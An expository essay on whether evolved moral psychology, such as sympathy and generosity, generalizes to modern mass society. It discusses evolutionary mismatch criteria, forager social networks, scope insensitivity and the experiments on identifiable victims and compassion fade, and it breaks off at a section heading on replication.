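# Does Evolved Moral Psychology Generalize Beyond the Setting It Evolved In?

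## What does it mean for moral psychology to generalize?

Moral psychology is the feelings and judgments with which people respond to one another's conduct and welfare, such as sympathy, guilt, gratitude, indignation, and the sense that an act is unfair. The term also refers to the academic study of these responses. Evolutionary researchers think natural selection shaped many of these responses while humans lived as hunter-gatherers, mostly among people they knew. People now rely on them in cities full of strangers, in markets, and on problems that involve millions of people they will never meet. Moral psychology generalizes if it keeps producing appropriate judgments and actions in situations unlike those in which it formed. Whether it does depends on the standard used to decide what is appropriate.

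### Why a trait evolved and how it works now

Natural selection acts on dispositions to feel or judge much as it acts on bones or enzymes. Suppose people differ in how readily they feel sympathy, part of the difference is heritable, and more sympathetic people leave more surviving descendants or help relatives who share their genes to do so. Sympathy then spreads, even if nobody has descendants in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* applies this point to psychological altruism, which is concern for other people for their own sake. A genetically based disposition to such concern evolves if and only if it propagates the genes behind it better than the alternatives do in the relevant circumstances. This explains why people have the concern without implying that it is disguised calculation rather than genuine concern.

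Biologists separate the two kinds of explanation using a scheme from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, which *Is a non-evolutionary psychology possible?* (Nettle and Scott-Phillips, 2023) applies to the study of the mind. One can ask what mechanism produces a behavior, how the mechanism develops in an individual, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it arose over the history of the species. For example, a father picks up a crying baby because the sound distresses him, and also because ancestors who did so raised more children. Both explanations can be true because they answer different questions.

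Suppose people have a disposition to help anyone in visible distress. Its function may have been to keep relatives and allies alive, but people can't directly perceive genetic relatedness or future favors. Instead, cues they can perceive, such as a face, a cry or a wound, trigger the urge to help. In the ancestral setting, meaning the range of physical and social conditions under which selection shaped the disposition, responding to these cues served that function often enough that helpers did better than non-helpers. If the setting changes, the urge still follows the cues. To predict what the disposition will do in a new setting, we therefore need to know which cues are present there as well as what it evolved for.

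Sexual aversion between siblings works this way. Nettle and Scott-Phillips note that people around the world tend not to feel attracted to those they grew up with, and that local custom decides who those people are. In an Israeli kibbutz where unrelated children grew up together, the cue of a shared childhood was present even though the children were not kin.

Evolved responses can still be flexible. Nettle and Scott-Phillips argue that the point of having a psychology is to register circumstances and respond to them. They criticize a popular story about obesity, in which people overeat because sugar and fat were scarce in the past and humans never evolved a limit on eating them. Physiologists have known for decades of mechanisms that regulate sugar intake, and obesity in the West mainly affects the poor, especially poor women, while those who can afford any food they like are more often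 slim. An account in which the body responds to an unpredictable food supply fits these facts better. The claim that people cannot care about strangers because they evolved in small groups resembles the obesity story, since it also explains a modern failing by an ancestral condition and leaves out the mechanism.

### The proper and the actual domain

In 1994, the anthropologist Dan Sperber introduced the terms "actual domain" and "proper domain", which *Modularity and Relevance* (Sperber, 2005) restates. A mental mechanism's actual domain is everything that meets its input conditions, the features a stimulus must have to trigger it. Its proper domain is the class of things it has the function of processing. The proper domain of face recognition is faces, but masks also trigger it, so its actual domain includes masks as well.

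Sperber and Hirschfeld (2004) explain in *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity* that the proper and actual domains never match exactly. A snake detector can miss a snake that looks like a stick (a false negative) and respond to a stick that looks like a snake (a false positive). Other species exploit this mismatch. Hover flies are good food for birds, but birds leave them alone because they have evolved the black and yellow stripes of wasps. Humans exploit the mismatch in one another far more than any other species does, with portraits, caricatures and make-up, often by exaggerating the features that trigger a response. Speech and pictures extend the actual domain further, so a capacity for classifying local plants and animals now also handles dinosaurs, dragons and a storybook wolf far more dangerous to people than real wolves are.

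Sperber and Hirschfeld assume that the mind consists largely of specialized parts, or modules. Cognitive scientists dispute this, and *Modularity* (Samuels, 2026) describes the debates as widespread. The distinction between a response's function and its triggers requires only the weaker assumption that the response has triggers and that these differ from its function. A disposition that a child partly learns also has triggers.

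In a new setting, the disposition to help can do three things that matter here. First, it can fail to activate, as when someone reads a casualty statistic and doesn't see or hear a victim. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* compares two events. In September 2015, newspapers printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy who had drowned on the way to Greece, and daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. In May 2016, about 700 refugees drowned, with considerably less press coverage and no comparable response from politicians. The comparison is a vivid illustration, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of victims, because press coverage also differed and the public had already lived through months of such news by 2016. The more controlled experiments in *The elusive power of the individual victim* did not find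 a difference between charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

The disposition can also misfire. A filmgoer may strongly want to comfort a crying character, even though the tears are an actor's. As with the mask and the face, the cue is present but nobody needs help.

A moral disposition can also extend to new situations, as when someone helps a stranger abroad. Zagefka (2021), in *Perceived human and material costs of disasters as drivers of donations*, studied British participants' giving to Syrian refugees (200 people) and to victims of severe weather in Eastern and Southern Africa (210 people). Perceived suffering drove donations, and material damage mattered because people took it as a sign of suffering. This fits a disposition that responds to distress, and it shows that people can respond to distress they infer rather than see. In *Charitable crowdfunding donation-intention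 estimation depending on emotional project images*, participants made similar decisions about giving whether the picture was happy or unhappy. Some explained in interviews that they felt sorry for the smiling beneficiaries because of their living conditions. Only fifteen donors gave interviews, so the evidence is slight, but it counts against treating a cue as something fixed, such as visible tears. A new situation needs to resemble the old ones less when people can infer or imagine the trigger.

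Sperber's terms do not distinguish misfiring from extension. If the function of the disposition was to aid relatives and allies, then the weeping actor and the stranger abroad are both inside its actual domain and outside its proper one. Failing to respond to a death toll from another continent would not be a false negative, because the victims were never among those the disposition evolved to help. Calling the response to the actor a mistake and the response to the stranger an achievement requires a standard from outside biology. Deciding who belonged to the proper domain also requires some knowledge of whom ancestral people lived among.

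### Whom ancestral people lived among

In the standard picture, human moral psychology evolved in nomadic bands of a few dozen people. *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki, 2022) reports that so many comparative studies of recent foragers arrive at a band size of about 25 that some researchers call it a "magic number". *Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) found that, in a sample of 32 present-day foraging societies and 5,067 people, the average person lived in a band with 28.2 adults. Most members of a band were not genetic relatives.

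Forager groups varied widely around the average size. In 1964, an anthropologist recorded nine camps of the !Kung of southern Africa, which ranged from 9 to 117 residents. Among the Mbuti of Central Africa, net hunters lived in camps of about 150 people, and their bow-hunting neighbors in camps of about 36. Foragers also gathered periodically in the hundreds, for initiations or around a stranded whale.

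Bands were not closed either. *Variability in the organization and size of hunter-gatherer groups* (Bird, Bird and colleagues, 2019) draws on fieldwork with the Martu of Australia's Western Desert and describes small camps with shifting membership inside a large and complex society. The best numbers on such networks come from Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*. They asked Ache people in Paraguay and Hadza people in Tanzania whether they had ever talked with, shared meat with or slept in the same camp as randomly chosen adults of their own sex, covering 1,201 pairs in all. They estimated yearly rates of contact from the answers and combined these with survival tables to get lifetime totals. An Ache man could expect to converse with 290 other men over his adult life and a Hadza man with 427, while a male chimpanzee interacts with about 21 other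 adult males. With women and children included, the human total comes to roughly a thousand people, far above the 150 that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar extrapolated from brain size.

These figures deserve some caution because they come from a model that assumes a constant rate of contact, and the Ache answers are based on memories of life before 1971, collected some forty years later. Many of the ties were also weak. Only 40% of the Hadza pairs had spoken at all during the seven years the interviews covered. Hill and colleagues are unsure how typical the two peoples are. Both had hostile neighbors and no long-distance trade, which would shrink their networks, but neither had territorial boundaries, which elsewhere might restrict contact.

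Some evidence about dealings with real strangers comes from *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* (Boyd and Richerson, 2022), which collects cases of mobile foragers who hunted, built and fought in large numbers. In 1771 a European traveler watched between 350 and 600 people drive caribou near the Coppermine River in Arctic Canada. The peoples of Northern California were wary of outsiders, but a trader could walk up to another tribe's village, announce himself and ask for his trade partner. Anyone who robbed or killed him would create a grievance that someone eventually had to pay for. Shells from the Pacific coast crossed the Sierra Nevada in quantity, but valuables nearly always passed from hand to hand, and no single trader carried them more than a few kilometers. Goods that traveled far are therefore weak evidence that people knew one another across the same distance.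 The same caution applies to *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia*, in which Grueter (2026) infers exchange networks at least 300,000 years old from the long-distance movement of raw materials.

All of this assumes that people in the distant past lived like recent foragers, and Singh and Glowacki give reasons to doubt that. Farmers and states had already taken over many of the richest river valleys and coasts, and had changed the leadership, movement and clan structure of the foragers who remained. Singh and Glowacki think that between about 129,000 and 11,500 years ago, some people lived in nomadic bands and others in large, settled, unequal communities. Those communities could have held a large share of the population even if they covered little land. If 499 of 500 equal patches of land were populated at !Kung densities and the other at the highest density known among New Guinea's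 foragers, about one person in four would live in that one patch.

Direct evidence is scarce. Most of the Pleistocene sites that suggest foragers were settled or unequal are European or Mediterranean and younger than 35,000 years, and rising seas have probably submerged many promising coastal sites. Boyd and Richerson say that their cases are not a random sample. The cases show that mobile foragers could cooperate in groups of hundreds, but we can only guess how often their Pleistocene ancestors did so.

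This uncertainty makes it harder to identify the proper domain of concern. If people dealt only with familiar individuals, selection would have tied sympathy to familiarity. If they often dealt with people they barely knew who shared their language or style of dress, selection may also have favored sympathy based on shared membership, as Singh and Glowacki suggest. A nation or a religion can provide that cue to millions of people. However, no reconstruction has ancestral people living among millions of strangers.

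### Three yardsticks for failure

We could judge whether moral psychology generalizes by biological fitness, that is, by whether a response helps to propagate the person's genes in the present setting. By this measure, a reader who is unmoved by a foreign death toll does nothing wrong, but a donor who sends money abroad every month probably does, unless the gifts improve her standing at home. Hardly anyone proposes fitness as a guide to conduct, but it still affects the argument. Some of the researchers whom Boyd and Richerson dispute call modern cooperation with strangers a maladaptation, even though it is very welcome by most moral standards.

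A response can also fail by the person's own considered principles, meaning those she would endorse if she knew the facts and had reflected on them. By this standard, feeling and doing nothing about 700 drowned is a failure for someone who believes that a foreign child's life matters as much as a local one, but not for someone who sincerely thinks that duties end at the border. A passage in Edge's *Evolutionary Psychology* uses a similar standard, people's own aims, when it warns that laws which satisfy intuitions formed in "a small world of relatives, friends, and neighbors" may regularly fail to bring about what people want. Such standards are hard to apply because many people have no settled principles on these matters, and the principles they do have may come partly from the feelings being judged.

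The remaining standard is an explicit moral theory. Under utilitarianism, which counts equal amounts of welfare equally no matter whose welfare it is, indifference to distant deaths is wrong, and it is worse the more people die. Under a theory that includes strong special duties to family and compatriots, much of that indifference may be excusable. Either theory gives a clear verdict, but only people who accept the theory have reason to accept its verdict.

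An evolutionary explanation does not determine which of these standards to use. FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, points out that explaining the origins of a cooperative trait requires only causes, whereas explaining what people think and do now also requires considering their reasons. A donor may give because a photograph moved her or because she concluded that she should, and in the second case a list of cues leaves out part of the explanation. A claim that moral psychology fails in the modern world is therefore incomplete until the standard is specified, since the same conduct can meet one standard but not another.

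Even when people agree on a standard for generalization, they disagree about whether evolved moral psychology can meet it. Pessimists think evolved morality is unfit for mass society. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu hold this view about collective dangers, and Friedrich Hayek, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby hold it about markets. Optimists, above all Peter Singer, think reasoning can extend moral concern well past the limits within which it evolved. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend a conditional view, that concern widens or narrows with people's ecological, economic and institutional circumstances. Grueter's review of friendly relations between groups supports this view.

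## How can a moral failing be shown to be an evolutionary mismatch?

Pessimists about evolved morality usually blame its failures on evolutionary mismatch, which means that a trait that worked in the ancestral setting works badly because the setting has changed. Almost every modern failing involves something that ancestral people lacked, so this explanation is easy to propose but much harder to support. Biologists and philosophers have set out what evidence it needs, mostly with insects and human diseases in mind, and much of what they require applies to moral feelings too.

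### Competing definitions

Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, describe a mismatch in terms of an old environment (E1), a new environment (E2) and a trait (T) that evolved in E1 and does harm in E2 that it didn't do in E1. One of their clearest examples is aquatic insects that lay their eggs on solar panels. The insects find water by the polarized light it reflects, and the light reflected by panels is even more strongly polarized. Researchers measured the reflections, let insects choose between surfaces, and added white, non-polarizing borders to the panels, which made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects. This case has evidence for the trait, the cue, both environments and the damage.

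Lloyd and colleagues usually measure harm by biological fitness, but they also accept harm to welfare, so a painful disease of old age can count as a mismatch even if it hardly affects reproduction. A mismatched trait need not have been useful in the earlier environment, E1. Birds on remote islands may have lost their fear of predators because fearlessness helped them, or only because nothing selected against it, but in both cases fearlessness became disastrous when mammals arrived.

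Some philosophers define a mismatch without reference to harm, as any change in the environment that prevents a trait from producing the effects for which selection favored it, or makes it worse at producing them. For example, mice that live where there are no cats have a mismatched ability to escape from cats, even though they are better off. Sympathy for strangers abroad may also be a mismatch under this definition, however much good it does, but under the definition of Lloyd and colleagues it is one only if it does harm, which depends on the measure of harm we choose.

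Griffiths and Bourrat (2023), in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*, offer a general form that makes this choice explicit. An organism with trait P is mismatched if, by some measure f, P does worse in the actual environment than it would in a reference environment:

f(P, actual) < f(P, reference).

In evolutionary mismatch, the reference is the ancestral setting and f is expected fitness, the average number of offspring across the conditions a population meets. Developmental mismatch arises within one lifetime. A water flea that detects chemical traces of predators grows armor. If it then lives in a pool without predators, it has wasted resources it could have used to reproduce. A moral example might be a child who learns to distrust people in a violent neighborhood and stays distrustful after moving to a safe one. Physiological mismatch involves the body's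 faster adjustments.

The water flea may make its mistake in the same environment in which its species evolved. Its cues are unreliable, so even the best rule for growing armor will sometimes give the wrong result. Griffiths and Bourrat therefore distinguish such errors, which occur at a predictable rate in the ancestral setting, from evolutionary mismatches, which arise because the environment changed and the cues stopped predicting what they used to. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) similarly caution in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* that anxiety under threat and pain after a loss, though unpleasant, can be the normal working of an evolved response.

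### Three criteria and a medical case

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, think researchers have assumed mismatch too readily and set three criteria for showing it. The condition should be more common or more severe in the new environment than in the ancestral one. Researchers should be able to tie it to a specific difference between the two environments. They should also identify a mechanism by which that difference causes the condition.

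For heart disease, the evidence on prevalence and environmental cause is good. The disease is rare among people who live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming, and their blood pressure and cholesterol rise little with age. They get 5 to 10 times as much daily physical activity as adults in industrial societies. Within industrial societies, people who are about this active have similarly low rates of heart disease. Exercise also makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation, which is part of a mechanism by which inactivity could cause heart disease.

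Lea and colleagues also want genetic evidence of past selection, but they find only a handful of clear cases. In the best one, there is evidence for the old benefit, the new harm and the inherited cause of both. Variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and are common in populations in Africa, where the parasites are widespread. In African Americans, the same variants raise the risk of kidney disease.

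To show a mismatch, researchers could identify the cue that triggers a moral response and show that adding or removing it changes what people do, as the white borders changed what the insects did. This is more realistic than expecting to trace a moral disposition to a single gene. They would still need separate evidence that the response was once useful, or at least harmless.

### Applying the criteria to large numbers

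Scope insensitivity means valuing help about the same however many individuals it would benefit, such as giving about as much to save 200 lives as to save 2,000. Researchers disagree about how far people behave this way, but suppose for now that they do, and that the proposed explanation is mismatch.

We first need to identify the mismatched trait, which may not be the failing itself. Lloyd and colleagues point out that clogged arteries may never have existed in the ancestral setting, so the disease is better seen as a result of older traits interacting with modern food. In the same way, indifference to a casualty figure may arise because our sympathy relies on sights and sounds, which a statistic lacks. Yong and colleagues describe a similarly weakened cue in frogs. Urban wetlands have thinner choruses of frog calls than natural ponds, and this impairs breeding.

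A mismatch claim also needs a description of the old environment. Griffiths and Bourrat treat that environment as a set of quantities, averaged over the conditions in which the trait evolved, rather than as one place and time. They think mismatch claims are safest when the quantity stayed roughly constant throughout human evolution and then changed in recorded history. The number of people whose misfortunes one can learn about looks like a good candidate, since even the wide networks of the Ache and Hadza were tiny by modern standards. Other common assumptions are less safe. For example, Yong and colleagues describe ancestral groups as kin-based, which doesn't fit the bands that Hill and colleagues studied.

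In the classic kind of mismatch, the trait stays the same and only its consequences change, so the prevalence criterion should be applied to the harm the trait causes. Scope insensitivity could still be a mismatch even if it is as common among foragers as in London, with both groups giving about the same for five people as for twenty. The harm would have to be more common now, such as preventable deaths that people would, by their own considered principles, have wanted to prevent. A forager who ignores numbers may lose little if the emergencies within reach rarely involve more than a few people.

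To test this, researchers would need to ask people in small-scale societies to give up food, labor or money for two people, then ten, then several hundred, some of them acquaintances and some strangers. They should vary whether participants see the people in need or only hear how many there are. If mismatch is the explanation, participants should give more as the number of people rises when they can see them, but their giving should level off when they only hear the number. Researchers should also record schooling, number words, wealth and exposure to news. Because separate societies differ in too many ways, the most useful design would follow a single society while some of its members move to towns, as Lea and colleagues recommend for studying disease.

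Data of this kind exist for health. Projects with groups including the Turkana of Kenya, the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Shuar of Ecuador combine anthropological fieldwork with medical measurements during rapid changes in lifestyle. The interviews with the Ache and Hadza covered past contacts, not what people would sacrifice for ten strangers or a hundred. The Swedish donations after Alan Kurdi's death and the British gifts to Syrian refugees come from industrial societies, so they can't show that the harm is more common there. Until someone compares them with measurements from non-industrial societies, the mismatch explanation remains a hypothesis. Even good measurements would leave some doubt, because present-day foragers and herders are only a stand-in for ancestral people.

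Several other explanations could produce the same behavior:

- **A general limit on number perception.** People may have only a vague sense of the difference between 200 and 2,000 of anything. They should then be just as insensitive when they judge quantities of grain or money. The limit might itself have evolved, but it wouldn't be a fact about sympathy.
- **Culture.** People may learn from others whose suffering counts and whether a good person multiplies. Sensitivity to numbers should then differ between societies with similar access to news, and schooling or migration should change it.
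- **A flexible response to present conditions.** People may attend to distant need only when they feel secure themselves. In that case the same person should become more sensitive to numbers as life gets safer, and less sensitive in a crisis.
- **A reasonable response to uncertainty.** A donor with $20 may doubt that the gift does ten times as much good because ten times as many people are in danger, and the donor is probably right. The insensitivity should shrink if people know that each extra life really depends on what they give.

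These explanations can be true together, and an experiment that only shows people giving the same for 200 as for 2,000 can't separate them.

### A worked dispute: generosity in one-shot games

In the dictator game, one of two anonymous strangers divides real money between them and can keep all of it. Many people give some away, even though the two will never deal with each other again. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the similar example of travelers who tip waiters in countries they never expect to revisit. *Humans expect generosity* reports that about half of people cooperate in related games where two strangers choose once whether to do so. The rules of these games seem to exclude the usual evolutionary explanations for kindness, which are kinship, repayment and reputation.

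On one view, giving in one-shot games is a mismatch. In the ancestral setting, people would meet nearly everyone they dealt with again, so they never evolved to treat one-off dealings differently. The generosity that benefited them then is a mistake in a one-shot game. If this view is right, learning that a game is one-shot should make little difference to how people play.

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that selection would favor generosity even in minds that can tell one-time dealings from repeated ones. Nobody can be certain that a dealing is the last one while both people are alive. A person can therefore err by cooperating with someone they will never meet again, which wastes one favor, or by cheating someone they will meet again, which may forfeit a long and profitable relationship.

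A simplified calculation shows how unequal these mistakes can be. Suppose a favor costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver, and a repeated relationship lasts ten rounds on average. Cooperators start by cooperating and then copy whatever their partner did last (the strategy known as tit for tat), while defectors never cooperate. With a cooperative partner, cooperating earns 2 in a one-shot dealing and 20 in a repeated one. Defecting earns 3 in either case, because the partner stops cooperating after the first round. Needless generosity thus costs 1, and needless selfishness costs 17. More generally, if c is the cost of a favor, b its benefit, n the average number of rounds, p the probability that the relationship is repeated and q the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperation pays when

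p × q × (n − 1) × (b − c) > c.

If half of all partners cooperate, a person should cooperate whenever the chance of meeting their partner again is greater than one in nine. Someone who is 85% sure of never meeting their partner again should therefore still cooperate, because the remaining 15% chance is above that threshold.

Delton and colleagues tested the idea with simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Agents were paired at random for one-shot or repeated interactions, and each received a cue about which kind it faced. No cue was conclusive, because the cues for the two kinds overlapped. In one set of simulations, agents formed the best possible beliefs from their cues, and selection shaped how often they cooperated when they believed an interaction was one-shot. In the other set, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection shaped how much evidence they needed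 before concluding that an interaction was one-shot. Both sets could produce agents that cooperated despite evidence that they would never meet their partner again.

If this is correct, one-shot generosity is not in itself an evolutionary mismatch. Like the water flea's wasted armor, it is an error that a good rule would have produced in the ancestral setting too. Modern life could still add a mismatch by making such errors more frequent, for example because people in cities meet many more strangers they will never see again. In a laboratory, people also weigh the experimenter's promise of anonymity against other cues, such as the sense that the other players belong to their own community. The account predicts that people give less, though often still something, as the evidence that an interaction is one-shot gets stronger. It also predicts that one-shot generosity evolves most easily where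 lasting relationships are valuable.

Other researchers attribute the giving to cultural learning. They argue that people absorb local norms about how to treat strangers, and that groups with cooperative norms did better than groups without them. If they are right, generosity in the same game should vary between societies along with their norms, even where the chance of meeting again is the same.

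Matthew Zefferman, who defends a cultural explanation, challenged the simulations in 2014 with four of his own. Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty*, reply that two of his four simulations reproduced the original result. The other two used a different mix of strategies, and one-shot cooperation did not evolve. Delton and Krasnow point out that in that mix an agent did better by defecting at the start even of a relationship that was certain to last, so it lost nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one. One-shot cooperation doesn't evolve in their own model under those conditions either. They concede that they assumed reciprocity had already evolved and didn't try to explain its origin, which Zefferman thinks requires cultural selection.

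That reply seems to answer the narrower challenge, but a simulation can only show that selection could have produced one-shot generosity without special cultural norms, not that it did. The experiments in *Humans expect generosity* don't settle the matter either. Participants expected others to be generous whatever the size of the stake and the social distance between the players. This fits a learned norm and counts slightly against the view that generosity depends on cues of future contact, but what people expect of others may differ from what governs their own giving. A better test would vary the chance of meeting again and the local norm separately.

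### Do mismatch claims follow the theorist's values?

Some philosophers object that mismatch claims in ethics mostly reflect the theorist's prior moral or political aims. Human psychology is so flexible that one can find an ancient disposition behind almost any modern complaint. Hayek, who wanted to defend markets, found one behind demands for just distribution. Persson and Savulescu observe that people respond badly to dangers such as climate change and nuclear terrorism, then add an account of morality's origins in small competing groups. Their observation would hold without the account, which also relies on disputed evidence about prehistoric conflict. According to the critics, the account mainly adds the impression that the failing must be hard to change. But showing that a failing evolved doesn't establish how hard it is to change, since evolved responses can vary with circumstances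 and cultural habits can last for centuries.

The best reply accepts that a mismatch claim, like any claim of moral failure, needs a stated standard. Bourrat and Griffiths point out in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine* that researchers in that field consistently use biological fitness. A moral theorist can choose another standard, and it is then a factual question whether a trait does worse by that standard in the new setting than in the old. Even someone who doesn't care about heart patients can find out whether inactivity harms them. The critics themselves accept that research can legitimately start from values.

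Lloyd and colleagues also argue that "just-so story", a phrase people use to dismiss mismatch claims, is only another name for an untested hypothesis, and that all hypotheses start out untested. I think they're right, but this doesn't answer the charge that the evolutionary part of a mismatch claim adds nothing. Answering that charge requires a mismatch hypothesis that leads to something people would have been unlikely to find by merely noticing the failing. The insect research met this standard, because knowing the cue led researchers to the white borders. A mismatch account of scope insensitivity would meet it too if it correctly predicted when foragers stop responding to larger numbers.

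### Could the old mechanisms have disappeared?

Mismatch arguments about morality also assume that we still have the old dispositions. Evolutionary psychologists defend this assumption by saying that natural selection builds complex mechanisms slowly and that human populations are genetically very similar. Garvey (2018), in *The evolution of morality and its rollback*, replies that breaking a complex mechanism is much easier than building one. Cave fish that no longer need eyes often lose them, and he suggests that we may have lost parts of our moral psychology in a similar way.

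Garvey suggests that the law made them unnecessary. Capuchin monkeys that receive cucumber while others get grapes for the same task often throw the cucumber away, and their own agitation is their only means of protest. People can leave much of the response to wrongdoing to police and courts, which may punish an offender even if the victim never complains. Garvey also cites experiments in which people who knew that a computer had stored some information remembered the information less well but were better at remembering which folder it was in. If people rely on the law just as readily, the psychological mechanisms it replaces may have weakened. This would not require genetic change, because children who grow up with legal institutions may develop differently.

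Garvey offers this as a conjecture and doesn't claim that the rollback has happened. His general point about speed is sound. Lea and colleagues note that some populations evolved the ability to digest milk as adults within the last 10,000 years, so "there has not been enough time" is a poor argument by itself. The memory experiments are weaker support, since people who rely on a computer to remember something haven't lost the ability to remember. The law also covers cheating and violence much better than it covers sympathy, and many people share money in dictator games though no court makes them.

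A defender of mismatch can therefore check whether a disposition exists today without inferring it from the Stone Age. It is harder to show that the disposition is the same one people had then. Lloyd and colleagues warn that a trait can be present in both the old and the new environment but have an entirely different mechanism in each. Garvey suggests looking for attitudes that occur in all cultures even though they are not obviously a good idea everywhere. Garvey also suggests checking whether people consistently experience or act on attitudes that are certainly cultural differently from those that may not be.

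## Does concern grow with the number of people in need?

Scope insensitivity needs an evolutionary explanation only if people are insensitive to the number of people in need. Popular accounts tend to confuse that claim with two others. One is diminishing concern, in which each additional life adds less concern than the one before, though the total still rises. The other is compassion fade, in which people feel or do less for many victims than for one. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and some of it changed sharply when researchers repeated the best-known experiments with larger samples.

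### What each claim predicts

A simple formula keeps the claims apart. Let V(n) be the amount someone would give to help n people, k the amount they would give to help one, and a an exponent that sets how fast the amount grows:

V(n) = k × n^a

For someone who would give $10 to help one person, the totals look like this:

| People helped | a = 1 | a = 0.5 | a = 0 | a = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
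| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 10 | $100 | $31.62 | $10 | $3.16 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $316.23 | $10 | $0.32 |

With a = 1, every life counts equally. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) treat this as the egalitarian standard, though they also allow for a curve that gets steeper once deaths threaten the survival of a whole group. With a = 0.5, the donor still gives more for more people, but the tenth person adds only $1.62 and the hundredth adds 50 cents. The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues call this pattern psychophysical numbing, because perceived brightness and loudness similarly grow more slowly as light and sound get stronger. With a = 0, the donor is completely scope insensitive, giving the same amount however many people are in need.

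An exponent between 0 and 1 cannot produce compassion fade, because total concern then rises or stays the same as the number of victims grows. A falling total requires a negative exponent, as in the last column, and this is the curve Slovic proposed for psychic numbing. Concern could also rise, flatten out and eventually drop. A steady fall from the second victim onward is a different hypothesis from a collapse after thousands of deaths, and an experiment with one, two and eight children can only test the early part of the curve.

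Someone can value each victim less as the numbers grow and still care more about the larger disaster. With a = 0.5, a person who would give $10 to a single victim would give $100 to a hundred victims, which is ten times as much in total but only $1 each.

The identifiable victim effect concerns whether victims are identified, not how many there are, so it doesn't belong on any of these curves. An experiment that compares one named girl with millions of anonymous people changes both identifiability and number.

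### The classic experiments

Some of the evidence for a flat curve comes from a study about saving birds. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon hired economists to examine surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect nature, because such a survey might determine the damages Exxon owed. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta what they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds. Depending on the version of the questionnaire, the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating waterfowl a year. The average amounts were $59, $59 and $71 in the better-fitting of two statistical models. If the amounts had grown in proportion to the number of birds, the last would have been $5,900. The actual figures imply an exponent of about 0.04.

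Each version had only about 270 usable answers, and Desvousges and colleagues note that the samples would have needed to at least double for the difference to be statistically significant. Their results therefore don't show that the exponent is exactly zero. Their other model gave $81, $80 and $123, which implies an exponent of only about 0.09. The dollar amounts aren't very reliable, because nobody had to pay. In a companion survey about oil spills, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when the question named that sum, but only 3% offered that much when they chose the figure.

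In 1997, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested whether concern for each additional life diminishes as the number at risk grows. Their participants judged it more beneficial to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than to save 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. A flattening curve predicts this. The number at risk falls from 11,000 to 6,500 in the small camp and from 250,000 to 245,500 in the large one. With a = 0.5 and k = 1, the value of the rescue is about 24 in the small camp and under 5 in the large one. But people would make the same judgment if they only compared the proportions saved, 41% of the small camp and 2% of the large one.

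Other experiments tested whether a specific victim attracts more help than an unspecified one. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) used a very weak kind of identification. In a laboratory game, students who had kept $10 could share it with a student who had lost the same amount. They gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the other student's number and $2.12 if they were about to draw it, although the number told them nothing about the person. In a field experiment around Pittsburgh, people gave $2.93 out of $5 toward a house for a family when a charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when it had yet to choose. The samples were small, with 76 and 234 people, and the field result was barely statistically significant.

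Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) used a much stronger contrast, between the story of Rokia, a starving girl in Mali, and statistics about hunger among millions. People gave more to Rokia, and adding the statistics to her story reduced their gifts. Teaching people about this bias mainly made them less generous to Rokia. The Decision Lab's *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, a consultancy's summary, reports that people gave $1.00 to the girl and $1.12 to the statistical victims after one version of the lesson, and $1.37 and $1.43 after the other. *The elusive power of the individual victim* lists several other differences between the appeals. Only Rokia's had a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help, while the other was a list of facts that covered adults as well as children.

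Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked just over a hundred students at the Hebrew University how much they would contribute toward a drug for one sick child or for eight, with or without the children's names, ages and photographs. The sum needed was the same for one child as for eight. Identifying a single child increased contributions, but identifying the group made no significant difference. In a further experiment with real money, people gave far more for a single child than for the group.

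In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues argued that the decline may begin with the second victim. In their first experiment, 208 Swedish students said they would give an average of 37.7 kronor to one child and 26.3 to two. When another 168 students gave real money, the averages were closer, at 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, and the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. A further 107 students saw appeals for one, two and eight children and gave an average of 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor. The average gift fell by about a seventh as the number of children grew eightfold, so the exponent is only about −0.08.

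Västfjäll and colleagues also asked 559 American students to choose between two plans for dealing with a chemical leak. The first plan had equal chances of 40 or 60 deaths, and the second had equal chances of 150 deaths or none. About half chose the second plan. That share fell to 34% when the plan's better outcome included the death of one named engineer, and to 40% when it included the deaths of three. One student explained that a specific death "made it seem all too real". But many others said they had liked the possibility of no deaths, which a single death removes whether or not the victim is named. The experiment had no version with one anonymous death, so it can't separate the two explanations.

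### What replication did to the evidence

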